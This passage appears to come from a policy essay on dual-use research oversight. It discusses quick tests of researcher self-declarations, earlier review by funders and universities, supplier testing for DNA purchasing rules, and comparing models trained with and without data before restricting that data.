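A server or funder could test a declaration in a few weeks. It might ask 200 authors two questions, perhaps adapted from the *Dual-Use Quickscan*, and have an expert answer the same questions about their work. If the answers often differed, it could rewrite the questions and retest them. Large institutions can collect such answers quickly, though quick answers may be inaccurate. In its notice on dangerous gain-of-function research, NIH (2025) required all its award holders to check their ongoing projects by 30 June of that year.

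Journal editors have long wanted universities and funders to act earlier. Nightingale reports that editors at the 2008 meeting were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and wanted others to review research from the start. In 2023 the American Society for Microbiology again argued for identifying risky work well before publication, in *ASM Responds to White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. Editors have an interest in passing on a difficult job, but early review needs less evidence to justify it than a hold on publication. If a university mistakenly asks a group to reconsider its training data, it can easily reverse the request before the work begins.

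A DNA purchasing rule needs evidence about suppliers, which NIST can gather by testing them repeatedly with harmless orders. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which papers or models are dangerous. Data restrictions need much stronger evidence. Anyone proposing one should first train two versions of a model, one with the data and one without, and compare them on harmless tasks. If the version trained without the data does nearly as well, the restriction would inconvenience researchers without making the model much safer.
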